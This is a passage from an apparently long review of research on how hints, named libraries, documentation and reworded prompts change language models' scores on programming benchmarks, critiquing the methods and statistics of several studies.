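Codeforces labels its problems with short tags, such as "greedy", "binary search" and "dp". "Dp" stands for dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a problem from the answers to smaller versions of it. A tag is a very brief hint about the method, and contestants can't see it during a contest.

Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, described by Li, Choi and colleagues in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), was trained on problems together with these tags. The real tags weren't available for new problems, so the researchers put random ones in the prompts and generated a very large number of programs. Most of the random tags must have been wrong, but they improved the results. The researchers thought they helped by making the programs more varied. In terms of the sum over methods, random tags spread the attempts over more methods,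 and the example tests in the problem statement could then remove many of the bad programs.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a correct brief hint. They had GPT-4o write 1,000 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench and dropped the problems it never solved. They then had a model describe a passing program in words, at various lengths, and gave the description to GPT-4o-mini as a hint. Descriptions of about ten tokens, or seven or eight English words, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy significantly, and longer ones raised it further.

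Ten tokens leave little room for code, so this is good evidence that a short idea can be enough. But the descriptions came from programs that had already passed the tests, so some may have clarified the task as well as naming a method. GPT-4o had also solved each problem at least once in 1,000 attempts, so the experiment covers methods that a similar model rarely finds, but not those it never finds.

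Wang and colleagues then built PlanSearch, which looks for the right idea without outside help. It prompts the model for several observations about a problem, combines them in pairs, and prompts for further observations based on each combination. The model turns each resulting set into a plan and then a program. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 200 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems with PlanSearch, compared with at most 60.6% with ordinary repeated sampling. Like AlphaCode's random tags, the observations make the attempts more varied, but unlike the tags, they are specific to the problem.

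PlanSearch helped much less with o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because adding one search method to another brings diminishing returns, and because o1-mini already solved over 90% of the problems when given many attempts.

### A tutor's hints on olympiad problems

In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) collected 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), which has four levels from bronze to platinum. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of them in one attempt. The researchers then chose 15 problems that neither GPT-4 nor the older GPT-3.5 had solved with any automatic method, and had a person tutor both models. GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

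The tutor had the official solution but wasn't allowed to reveal the correct algorithm, point to the exact faulty lines or explain what the model had misunderstood. It could offer general concepts, useful data structures, worked examples and brief comments on what was wrong. The model could write up to five programs in a conversation but run only one of them against the tests, and it had three attempts at each problem.

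Many of the hints ruled out a method. For one problem, the tutor told GPT-4 not to use a heap (a data structure that quickly finds the smallest item in a collection), and for another, not to use dynamic programming. GPT-4 then found a working strategy by itself. In a third problem, GPT-4 had simulated a process one step at a time, and the tutor gave away a good part of the method by asking whether it could use the order of the cows to "directly calculate the number of steps necessary".

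At least one hint corrected a misreading of the problem instead of supplying an algorithm. In The Lost Cow, a farmer starts at position x and searches back and forth, going to x + 1, then x − 2, then x + 4. GPT-4 tended to add each distance to the farmer's current position, which gives x + 1, x − 1 and x + 3. When the tutor restated the rule from the problem statement that each distance is measured from x, GPT-4 wrote a correct program.

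The result is impressive, but it does not cleanly measure hint gain. As in the Copilot study, the person giving the hints saw each failed program, and nobody gave GPT-4 the same number of tries with uninformative comments. The study also provides little evidence about advanced methods, because 13 of the 15 problems came from the bronze level, which requires no formal knowledge of algorithms.

GPT-3.5 received the same kind of help and still failed. Shi and colleagues report that it kept making changes unrelated to the tutor's comments. Two models that both score zero can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to a solution.

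### Scores without the hint

Shi and colleagues also tested help that needs no tutor. Their system searched the other USACO problems for similar ones and added them to the prompt with their solutions, which raised GPT-4's score from 8.7% to 14.3%. The score reached 20.2% when the model could also revise its program after seeing its results on the sample tests. Textbook chapters on algorithms helped less, giving 10.3% on their own.

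A similar solved problem often contains the method needed or a similar one. Shi and colleagues found that supplying similar problems without their solutions gave almost no benefit. For a third of the newly solved problems, the system had retrieved another problem with the same setting, such as the gold version of a platinum problem. The two versions usually need different algorithms, so copying the solution wouldn't work, but the system still gets more help than a contestant does.

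Later USACO scores need the same caution. The models had help, so their scores can't serve as a no-hint baseline. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with the retrieval system from the 2024 study. The leaderboard's website, run by Princeton, lists 69.1% for GPT-5 and 64.8% for o4-mini at its high reasoning setting. Both are far above the 12.5% that GPT-4 had scored when it received both similar problems and textbook chapters.

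They do show how much a model can gain by reasoning for longer. With the same retrieval system, o4-mini scored 53.1% at its low reasoning setting, nearly 12 points less than at its high setting. This difference is close to the average gain from an expert's editorial in the experiment by Hadhoud and colleagues, although the problems and models are different.

Contest results better show what models can do when nobody supplies the method. At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, Google's Gemini solved 10 of the 12 problems and OpenAI's system solved all 12. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a test held during the 2026 IOI, an olympiad for school students. The system worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27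 and a gold medal required 361.12. Because the test took place during the contest, the solutions could not have been in the training data.

Ginsburg describes the system as a model trained on 22,000 selected contest problems, combined with a search procedure that generates varied solutions, evaluates them and refines them. On the 2025 IOI problems, a small version scored 130 points before this training and 291 after it. The search procedure raised the score to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. No one told the model which algorithm to use, but the training and the search both made it more likely to find a good one.

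General-purpose models have since reached similar levels. On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 100% on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard for olympiad problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol had 96.89%. Olympiad organisers publish their problems after each contest, so contamination is harder to rule out here than in a live test.

Models that score this high can gain almost nothing from an editorial. The editorial experiment tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its average gain of 14.5 points does not describe the best models of late 2026. Measuring hint gain for the newest models requires harder problems.

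### Carrying out an algorithm by hand

In a contest, the model writes a program and a computer runs it. Some reasoning tests instead ask the model to carry out the algorithm itself, and supplying it can then have a very different effect.

The best-known case is a test by Apple researchers. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others on top of it. As a program, it takes only a few lines:

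```python
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print(source, "->", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

The program is short, but with n disks the solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out the moves, and they did well with few disks but failed completely with more. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers saw this as a sign of limits in the models' ability to follow logical steps.

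*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that lists the model Claude Opus as its first author, disputed this interpretation. Lawsen later described it as a joke, but its two main arguments are worth considering. It argues that long solutions don't fit into the space the models had for their answers, and that the models could write a program to solve the puzzle. Several models succeeded when asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks.

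The argument about space is right for the largest puzzles. If each move takes about ten tokens, 15 disks require over 300,000 tokens, well above the 64,000-token limit in Apple's test. But ten disks require only about 10,000, so the limit doesn't explain failures at that size.

Small errors could explain many of these failures. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and a single wrong move spoils the solution, its chance of success is 0.999 raised to the number of moves, or about 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and less than 2% for twelve. Accuracy collapses even though the model is equally reliable at every step. This is only an illustration, since real errors probably aren't independent, but it shows why adding the algorithm to the prompt might not help. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and the models had probably already learned it.

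Writing the program is weak evidence of reasoning, because it is one of the most common exercises in recursion (having a function call itself) and a model could produce it by completing a template. The reply shows that the models could state the method in code, but not that they could have worked it out.

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (2026) separates writing an algorithm from carrying it out, using 40 kinds of algorithmic task. The model either reasoned in ordinary words, wrote a program and worked through it without running it, or wrote a program that a computer then ran. Working through the program was only 0.15 percentage points better than reasoning in words, while having a computer run it was 31.6 points better.

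Writing the method as code therefore made almost no difference until something reliable ran it. This fits the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, where the models could write the program but couldn't carry out a thousand steps without a mistake. When a test requires the final answer but doesn't let the model run code, a hint gain near zero may mean only that the model already knew the method and made mistakes carrying it out.

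## What changes when the prompt names a library

Naming a library in the prompt can save the model from finding a method and from writing much of the code, because the library already implements the method. An editorial explains a method, but the model still has to write the whole program.

One simple task is to find the length of the shortest route between two towns, given a list of roads and their lengths. With only Python's standard library, the program needs its own code to search the road network.

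```python
import heapq

def shortest(roads, start, end):
    near = {}
    for a, b, km in roads:
        near.setdefault(a, []).append((b, km))
        near.setdefault(b, []).append((a, km))
    queue, done = [(0, start)], set()
    while queue:
        dist, town = heapq.heappop(queue)
        if town == end:
            return dist
        if town not in done:
            done.add(town)
            for other, km in near.get(town, []):
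                heapq.heappush(queue, (dist + km, other))
```

This is Dijkstra's algorithm, which always continues from the nearest town it hasn't processed yet. If the prompt adds "use NetworkX", a Python library for networks, the program can be much shorter.

```python
import networkx as nx

def shortest(roads, start, end):
    graph = nx.Graph()
    graph.add_weighted_edges_from(roads)
    return nx.shortest_path_length(graph, start, end, weight="weight")
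```

When the prompt names the library, the model is likely to choose only among functions for building and searching networks, one of which performs nearly the whole task. So naming the library can make the model more likely both to pick a workable method and to implement it correctly.

Naming a library reveals more of the method in some tasks than in others. "NetworkX" reveals little in a task about towns and roads, which already look like a network. It reveals much more if the task is to turn "cold" into "warm" by changing one letter at a time, using real words and as few steps as possible. There, the name suggests the main idea, which is to treat the words as points in a network and connect those that differ by one letter.

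The short program also requires knowledge that the long one doesn't. Without `weight="weight"`, NetworkX counts roads instead of kilometres. If two roads of different lengths join the same towns, `nx.Graph` keeps only the last one in the list, so the answer can be too long. A model that can implement Dijkstra's algorithm correctly can still make either mistake.

### Benchmarks that fix the library

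*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts 451 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into 1,000 data-science problems. Each problem uses one of seven libraries, including NumPy for numerical arrays, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. The prompt describes the problem and gives the surrounding code, and the model fills in the missing lines. The best model of the time, a version of Codex, scored 43.3% overall, ranging from 30.1% on pandas to 57.0% on Matplotlib.

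For 19.4% of the problems, the checker also requires or forbids certain functions or keywords. One problem, for example, forbids for-loops, which would give the right numbers but run much more slowly than NumPy's operations on whole arrays. In such problems, using the library properly is part of the specification, so naming it states a requirement as well as giving a hint.

Lai and colleagues also checked how much Codex relied on memorised answers, using 20 exercises from numpy-100, a collection copied thousands of times on GitHub. Codex scored 72.5% on the original exercises, but only 23.6% after small changes such as asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. In 36% of cases, it still gave the answer to the original exercise. Similar changes to DS-1000 problems lowered its score by only 9.0 points, perhaps because fewer copies of those answers exist online. Success with a familiar library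 can therefore come partly from memorised answers.

BigCodeBench, a later and widely used benchmark, has 1,140 Python tasks, about 150 of which form its Hard set. Models receive either a long, structured description inside the code or a brief request in ordinary words. They still score well below the human baseline of 97%, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). *The Capability Frontier* (2026) gives 35.8% for the best single model, probably on the Hard set, since much smaller models score higher on the full benchmark.

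Some of the remaining failures have causes outside the models. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 to 32 billion parameters had 50 attempts at each task. They produced at least one correct program for about 75% to 77% of tasks, and this share varied by no more than 1.5 points with model size. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, the largest model should have done clearly better than the smallest.

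Faulty tasks are a likely reason for this ceiling. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports an audit in which language models flagged 57% of the tasks, most often for ambiguous descriptions or faulty tests. One test requires three files in the same folder to all be named `txt`, which is impossible. The audit may overcount, since the researchers checked only five of its verdicts against those of a stronger model. But it found nine of ten bugs that users had reported, without seeing the reports.

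### Which libraries models choose by themselves

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) examined what models do when the prompt names no library. It used 525 BigCodeBench tasks whose descriptions don't mention the libraries in the reference solution. Eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each wrote three programs per task. The prompt required an external library, meaning one that doesn't come with Python, but left the choice to the model.

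All eight models used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib the most, and each used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. Those answers may still be correct, since a correct program can differ from the reference. The requirement to use an external library may have encouraged unnecessary imports, although Twist and colleagues found similar preferences with less strict prompts.

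The models also favoured older libraries. They used pandas in 58% of the computation tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. For a web server project, they chose Flask in 88% of responses and the newer FastAPI in 9%.

Twist and colleagues then had the models rank the best libraries for five kinds of project and compared the rankings with the libraries the models used. Only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and project showed a significant correlation, though many models used just one or two libraries per project, which left little data to correlate. Still, the mismatch suggests that a model can have learned about a suitable library without using it, much as it can have learned a method that it rarely uses. In that case, naming the library helps the model select it but doesn't teach the model anything new. The study recorded which libraries the programs imported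 but not whether the programs worked, so its results can't be used to calculate a hint gain.

Agents working on existing projects seem to choose from a wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of code changes that agents proposed. The agents imported libraries in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency, a library the project didn't already rely on, in only 1.3%. One likely reason for the wider range is that the project's files show which libraries it uses, so an agent can learn a library's name even when the prompt doesn't include it.

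### Renaming a familiar library

If naming a library helps a model recall familiar functions, it should help much less when those functions have new names. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested this by turning pandas into a made-up library called Monkey. For example, `dataframe` became `knowledgeframe` and `isin` became `iscontain`, but the functions still did the same things. On 101 problems, Codex's pass@1 fell from 18.88% to 1.47%.

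That drop is weak evidence about reasoning, because a program that calls `isin` will fail if the function is now `iscontain`, and neither a model nor a person could be expected to guess the new name. It is fairer to supply the new names. When Zan and colleagues added the documentation entries for the functions each solution needed, Codex's score rose only to 3.58%, recovering about an eighth of the loss.

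However, each entry contained only the function's name, its inputs and the first sentence of its description, with no examples of use. Someone who knew pandas might recognise it despite the new names and work out the missing details, but Codex mostly failed to do so. This suggests that much of Codex's success with pandas depended on having seen the usual names in their usual combinations.

Documentation helped far more with TorchData, a real library that was new at the time. On 50 problems, the documentation entries raised Codex's score from 7.16% to 25.03%. Its pass@100 rose from 23.75% to 56.75%, while on Monkey it rose from 7.31% to 12.61%. One possible reason is that 60% of the TorchData problems need only one function from the library, so the model doesn't have to combine several to solve them.

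### How far documentation helps

Newer models also benefit from documentation, but they still fail many tasks. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote problems for two recent Python libraries, numba-cuda and ndonnx, and chose models that had probably not seen the relevant versions in training. They then gave the models the full specification of every library function the solution needed. The table compares some of their pass@1 results with those of Zan and colleagues.

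| Model | Library | Without documentation | With the needed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Monkey (renamed pandas) | 1.47% | 3.58% |
| Codex | BeatNum (renamed NumPy) | 6.95% | 8.59% |
| Codex | TorchData | 7.16% | 25.03% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | numba-cuda | 8.13% | 13.10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ndonnx | 15.86% | 30.36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | numba-cuda | 29.95% | 39.04% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ndonnx | 27.22% | 37.87% |

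Zhang and colleagues found that a model could solve some of the tasks by writing the needed functions itself, so the scores without documentation don't mean that the models had already learned the libraries.

Some failures occurred because the model ignored or misread the documentation it was given. In one task, the entry for `ndonnx.multiply` states that at least one input must be an ndonnx array, and another entry explains how to create one. DeepSeek-Coder, a smaller model, skipped the conversion and got the error described in the entry. In another task, it called `ndonnx.where` with one argument, although the entry lists three. *Learning from Execution* (2026) notes that a model using a private library also has to know how the library's functions work together, which separate entries may not explain.

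Giving the model only the entries it needs also hints at the method, because a list of three functions out of several hundred reveals which operations the solution uses. When a search system chose two entries for each problem instead, Codex scored 17.98% on TorchData, about 7 points lower than with the right entries. Some of that difference could be due to the lost hint, and some to the search missing a function the program needed.

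A worked example can give away even more of the solution. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that documentation improved results on four less common libraries by 83% to 220%, and that code examples helped the most. These are relative gains, so a rise from 10% to 20% would count as 100%. But the researchers made each task by removing a line from an example in the documentation, and in most of their experiments they gave the model documentation that still included the complete example. For a task about adding two arrays with the library Ivy, the prompt could therefore contain the missing call to `ivy.add`. These experiments show that models can find and copy a relevant line. The researchers also ran a separate experiment with different examples, which is closer to what a programmer faces, and they warn that an example that doesn't fit the task can mislead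 the model.

Training on examples that use a library also seems to help. Zhang and colleagues trained models on automatically generated problems and solutions for each library, which raised their scores by 13.53 to 31.66 points over prompts without documentation. None of the models in these experiments is among the strongest of late 2026, so current models may use documentation much better. But the results for the older models suggest that using a library takes more than knowing which functions exist.

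### When the library has changed

A library's name may not be specific enough, because functions change between versions. The call `tf.math.reciprocal(A)`, for instance, works only in newer versions of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Lai and colleagues therefore fixed the version of every library in DS-1000. If the tests depend on a version that the prompt doesn't give, a model may fail because the prompt is incomplete.

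*GitChameleon* (2024) has 116 problems about real changes to popular Python libraries, including eight versions of NetworkX. Models have usually seen these versions in training, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a version number leads them to recall the right form of a call. In the Monkey experiment, by contrast, the model has to learn the new names from the prompt.

*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces a stricter test, VersionExec, which runs each program under both an old and a new version of the library. It excludes tasks where the same program works under both versions, because those can't reveal a version mistake. The paper also describes earlier work in which documentation for the right version improved code completion for eight changing libraries.

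### Libraries that don't exist

Naming a library can also do harm if the name is wrong. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) studied how often models write programs that import non-existent packages (a package is a library in the form people download and install). The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on requests for code in Python, JavaScript and Rust. Between 0.22% and 46.15% of replies included at least one non-existent package, depending on the model and language.

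Krishna and colleagues found that models produced non-existent packages nearly twice as often when the prompt named something that doesn't exist as when it left the choice of package to the model. They warn that they made far fewer attempts with invented names, so the factor of two is only a rough estimate. The models are also older, and larger models generally made the mistake less often.

The measured rate of nonexistent packages also depends on how researchers count them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models did not exist. The rate would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python, which the public package list omits, as nonexistent. Adding retrieved information to the prompt lowered the rate to 11.5%.

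A program that imports a missing package normally just fails. The greater danger is that an attacker notices which package names models tend to invent and publishes malicious code under one of them. Krishna and colleagues give the example of `securehashlib`, a plausible name for a password library that doesn't exist. An agent that tries to install such a package would get an error today, but could install malicious code once an attacker registers the name.

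A misspelt name differs slightly from an invented one, because the model may recognise the intended library. If the prompt says "use pandsa", the model could correct the name to `pandas`, point out the mistake or copy it into the program. The rate for invented names doesn't show how often each happens. An experiment on misspellings would have to count the three responses separately, since a silent correction produces a working program but may hide the error from the person who made it.

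A model's tendency to follow a name can also be useful. Krishna and colleagues advise developers to name the package they want, because this makes the model much more likely to use it. Developers who know that a package exists can therefore name it both to guide the model and to guard against it choosing a different one.

### Does relying on a library count against a model?

Programmers routinely use libraries. If the question is whether a model can produce working software, a correct program that calls `shortest_path_length` is as good as one that implements Dijkstra's algorithm, and often better, because other people have already tested the library's code. A model's failure without the library matters more if the question is whether it could have found or written the algorithm. Davis was addressing this second question when he objected to crediting Codex with mathematics that SymPy had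 done.

A test can separate these questions by changing only the help the model gets and keeping the tasks, hidden tests, library version and number of attempts the same. For the road problem, the baseline would be a prompt that names NetworkX, and three other conditions could each test something different.

| Change from naming NetworkX | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The library is available, but the prompt doesn't name it | The model needs help choosing a library or a method |
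| The library and its functions have new names, and the prompt includes the full manual | The model relies on familiar names and calls |
| The library isn't available | The model has trouble finding or writing the algorithm itself |

The tests should accept any correct program. Otherwise, a model that wrote its own search would fail for not importing NetworkX. The manual should cover the whole library, because listing only the functions the task needs would reveal part of the method.

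Comparing models with programmers requires testing both under the same conditions. Someone who has used pandas for years would probably also work more slowly and make more mistakes with Monkey at first, even with the manual open. Zan and colleagues didn't have programmers solve the Monkey problems, so there is no human score to compare with Codex's 3.58%.

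## The same task reworded, disguised or altered

Codex could use pandas but struggled with the same library under new names. Researchers have run similar tests by changing how the tasks themselves look. When the method stays the same, such a change should lower a model's score much more if the model recognises the task and fills in a familiar program than if it works out the method from the requirements.

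A change to the prompt can affect only the wording, only the story and names, or the task itself. The table shows each kind of change applied to the pair-counting task.

| What changes | New version of the task | Does the stock program still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Find how many pairs of entries in the list sum to the target. | Yes |
| Story and names | A customer wants to spend a gift card in full on exactly two items. Given the price of every item in the shop, count the possible purchases. | Yes |
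| The task itself | Count the pairs of numbers in the list that differ by the target. | No |

A hash table still works well for the last version, but the program has to look up both x − target and x + target. If the target is 0, these are the same number, and the program must not count it twice.

A lower score after such a change doesn't prove recall. A story mixes the requirements with other details, which makes them harder to pick out, and it can change the specification by accident. Prices in the shop story are never negative, for example, so a program could reasonably rely on that and then fail the original tests, which include negative numbers. An altered task may also be harder than the original, and some of the difference between any two scores is due to chance.

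### A sentence that names no method

One HumanEval task is to return the largest even number between x and y, or −1 if there is none. Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, found that Copilot's program returned the smallest even number instead. When they added "Write a quick algorithm to solve this problem." to the prompt, Copilot wrote a correct program. The added sentence contains no new requirement and names no algorithm. If they had instead added "start from y and step down to an even number", they would probably have seen the same success and attributed it to the method given in the prompt.

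Across HumanEval as a whole, the same sentence lowered Copilot's score from 31.1% to 21.95% and Codex's pass@1 from 22.44% to 17.38%. Copilot wrote only one program per prompt, so its success on the even-number task may have been luck. Codex's drop is less likely to be luck, because each of its scores averages 100 programs per problem.

Other irrelevant additions changed the scores. Naming Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, as the file's author lowered Copilot's score to 21.95% but slightly raised Codex's, to 23.68%.

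An experiment on method hints therefore needs an uninformative comparison hint, a sentence of similar length and style that reveals nothing about the solution. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks from the specification alone, 70% when the prompt names the algorithm, and 40% when it contains an uninformative sentence instead. The hint gain is 40 points, but only 30 of them depend on the hint's content. If the uninformative sentence had lowered the score to 20%, as a similar sentence did for Copilot, naming the algorithm would account for 50 points, more than the hint gain. Using several such sentences is better, since their effects differ so much.

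*COCO* (2023) suggests another comparison. It takes a program that the model has already written, picks out a feature such as a `while` loop, and adds a request for that feature to the original instruction. The first program already meets the longer instruction, so *COCO* counts it as an inconsistency if the new program behaves differently. The added request reads like a method hint, but it only names a feature that the model had already used. An experimenter should also rerun the original instruction to see how often the behaviour changes without the addition.

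Choosing among wordings after seeing the results inflates scores, as in the Codex mathematics papers. In the study by Döderlein and colleagues, Codex scored 52.67% at temperature 0 with the best single wording. Choosing the best of the 19 wordings for each problem raised the score to 74.99%.

### Differences between identical prompts

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores vary when the prompt stays the same. They took 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programming interviews, and ran 16 models five times on each problem with each of two prompts. On average, about 80% of problems got the same verdict on all five runs. The variation on the other 20% was enough that, when the models were ranked, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models were too close to separate statistically.

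Their measure of consistency is the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in results that lies between problems and not between runs of the same problem. If every run of a problem gave the same verdict, ρ would be 1. The median across models was 0.744. For a model with average success rate μ, the variance of its score on a fixed set of N problems, with R runs of each, is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\mu(1-\mu)}{N R}$$

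With 100 problems, one run of each and a success rate of 50%, the standard deviation of the score is about 2.5 points. Two scores from the same prompt would then differ by more than 7 points about one time in twenty. With five runs per problem, that threshold falls to about 3 points.

But repeating runs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval for performance on new problems by at most 23%. With 99 problems, their design can't reliably detect a prompt effect smaller than about 5 points. All their figures come from one benchmark at temperature 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably produce more variation.

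### Replacing words with synonyms

Run-to-run variation matters a great deal when a study attributes success in coding to memorisation. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems* (Jo, Engelmann and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o solved 63% of 1,191 LeetCode questions. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace one, two or three keywords with synonyms in each of the 750 questions it had solved. It solved 93%, 90.9% and 90.7% of the reworded questions, respectively. They conclude that the model relies on surface patterns rather than reasoning.

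The comparison score of 100% comes from the selection, since the set contains only questions that GPT-4o had just solved. Some of those successes will have been lucky, and a second run of the unchanged prompts would also have scored below 100%. If a model has passed a problem once, the chance that it passes again is, on average,

$$\mu+\rho(1-\mu)$$

With μ = 0.63 and the median ρ of 0.744, this gives about 90%, almost exactly the score after two or three replacements. Across the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, which gives 85% to 98%. The whole fall could therefore be ordinary variation, but the models and settings differ, so this doesn't prove that the synonyms had no effect.

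The design also leaves out improvements, since GPT-4o might have solved some of the 441 questions it had failed if they had been reworded. Even if the fall is real, the model still solved more than nine in ten of the reworded questions, so it can't have depended much on the exact wording.

Jo and colleagues' better evidence is that GPT-4o did worse on newer medium and hard questions, which are less likely to have been in its training data. Memorisation would explain this, but so would newer LeetCode questions being harder than older ones with the same difficulty label. The study didn't test models that reason at length before answering, so its results are weak evidence about current systems.

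### Hidden names and added stories

Function names can matter more than the task description. Döderlein and colleagues tested this on 300 LeetCode problems, many of which have solutions on GitHub. The table compares Codex's pass@1 in Python on these problems and on HumanEval.

| Prompt | LeetCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3% | 22.44% |
| Description deleted | 41.0% | 7.74% |
| Function name replaced by random characters | 16.3% | 19.76% |

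On LeetCode, deleting the description improved Codex's score, while replacing the function's name with random characters nearly halved it. Codex probably recognised many of the problems from the function's name and inputs, since it solved more of them without their descriptions. On HumanEval, where it had no published solution to recall, the description mattered far more than the name. Deleting the description didn't help in every programming language, and in C it lowered the LeetCode score from 18.3% to 11.7%. Random characters are also a strange function name, and a neutral one such as `solution` would have made a fairer comparison.

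Rewriting a problem as a story changes much more of the text. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to rewrite each of 100 LeetCode problems in seven ways. Some rewrites turned the problem into a story or a game, and others moved it to a new setting, changed the examples, added distracting constraints or reversed the goal. The headline results range from a fall of 42.1 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with distracting constraints to a rise of 35.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B with changed examples.

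Many of the rewrites changed the task. A model rated how well each kind of rewrite preserved the original logic, on a scale from 1 to 10. Stories scored 8.89, but distracting constraints scored only 3.82, so the headline fall comes from prompts that often no longer described the same problem. For example, one constraint says the input is a palindrome, which reads the same forwards and backwards. Roh and colleagues call these additions logically inert, but a program that relies on this one is correct for the new prompt and fails on any input that isn't a palindrome.

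The reversed goals, which scored 1.83 and 2.56, are worse still because the tests often didn't change with the prompt. For a task about counting passengers over 60, several models solved the reversed problem and failed the tests, while Qwen2.5-Coder passed by ignoring the reversal and solving the original problem. Roh and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but still conclude that the models can't reverse a goal.

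The paper's results also disagree with each other. Adding up its separate results for easy, medium and hard problems turns the fall of 42.1 points into one of 64, and the rise of 35.3 into one of 12. The same thing happens with the story versions:

| Model | Original problems solved | Reported change with stories | Change from the results by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | +2.4 | −1 |
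| DeepSeek-14B | 88% | +3.2 | −7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | −26.6 | −49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59% | +20.7 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | +25.7 | +3 |

A likely reason is partial credit. One reported overall score is 47.89%, which would be impossible if a model wrote one program for each of 100 problems and every program either passed or failed. If the overall scores give credit for passing some of the tests but the scores on the original problems don't, the comparison exaggerates every rise and understates every fall.

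On the stricter count, seven of the nine models did worse with stories, but eight of the nine changed by no more than 7 points, a difference that reruns of the same prompt could produce. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved all 33 easy problems in their original form but only 16 as stories. Requirements missing from the stories can't easily explain this drop, because Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 94 of the 100 stories. In one problem that the rewriter had moved to a new setting, Claude restated the goal correctly but then wrote a program for a much simpler goal. This could mean that it relied on familiar wording to find the right program. But a DeepSeek model with only 7 billion parameters solved 32 of the 33 easy stories, so a fault in how the experiment ran Claude is also possible.

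Checking the rewrites by hand would settle some of these doubts. Akli and colleagues, who made prompts vaguer or less complete, had a model judge their changes and three researchers check a sample of 100.

### When a story helps

*StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) turned problems into stories to improve results. Across 11 models and three benchmarks, pass@10 rose by an average of 18.7% relative to the original prompts, or about 7 percentage points. The stories must have added something, because a model that depends on recognising the task should do worse with a story, and one that works from the requirements should do about the same.

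The rewriting may have added the method to the prompt. Before writing each story, the rewriting model chose an algorithm from eight categories and built the story around it. Correct programs then used the chosen algorithm more often than they did with the original prompts. Jang and colleagues present this as evidence that stories guide models towards the right strategy, but a hint about the method would have the same effect.

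Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, wrote the stories for the eight open models, so its choice of algorithm could also help them. Their average score on Codeforces problems rose from 18.96% to 28.58%. With stories written by three of the open models, the average was only 22.3% to 23.5%, compared with 18.01% for the original prompts. The two comparisons handle invalid stories differently, but the gap suggests that much of the gain depended on which model wrote the stories.

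The stories also made the attempts more varied. The ten attempts at each problem came from five different stories, each used with and without the original text. The baseline's ten attempts all came from one prompt at a temperature of 0.2, which tends to produce similar programs. Like the random tags in AlphaCode's prompts, five stories could raise pass@10 by leading the model to try different methods, even if no single story was better than the original. Ten attempts spread over five plain paraphrases would be a fairer baseline.

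Neither explanation is complete. When Jang and colleagues forced the rewriter to use unsuitable genres, such as legal or administrative documents, the stories helped less, even though the rewriter still chose an algorithm first. The genre therefore seems to matter too, perhaps because a programming problem is hard to state clearly as a legal document.

### Tasks that need a different program

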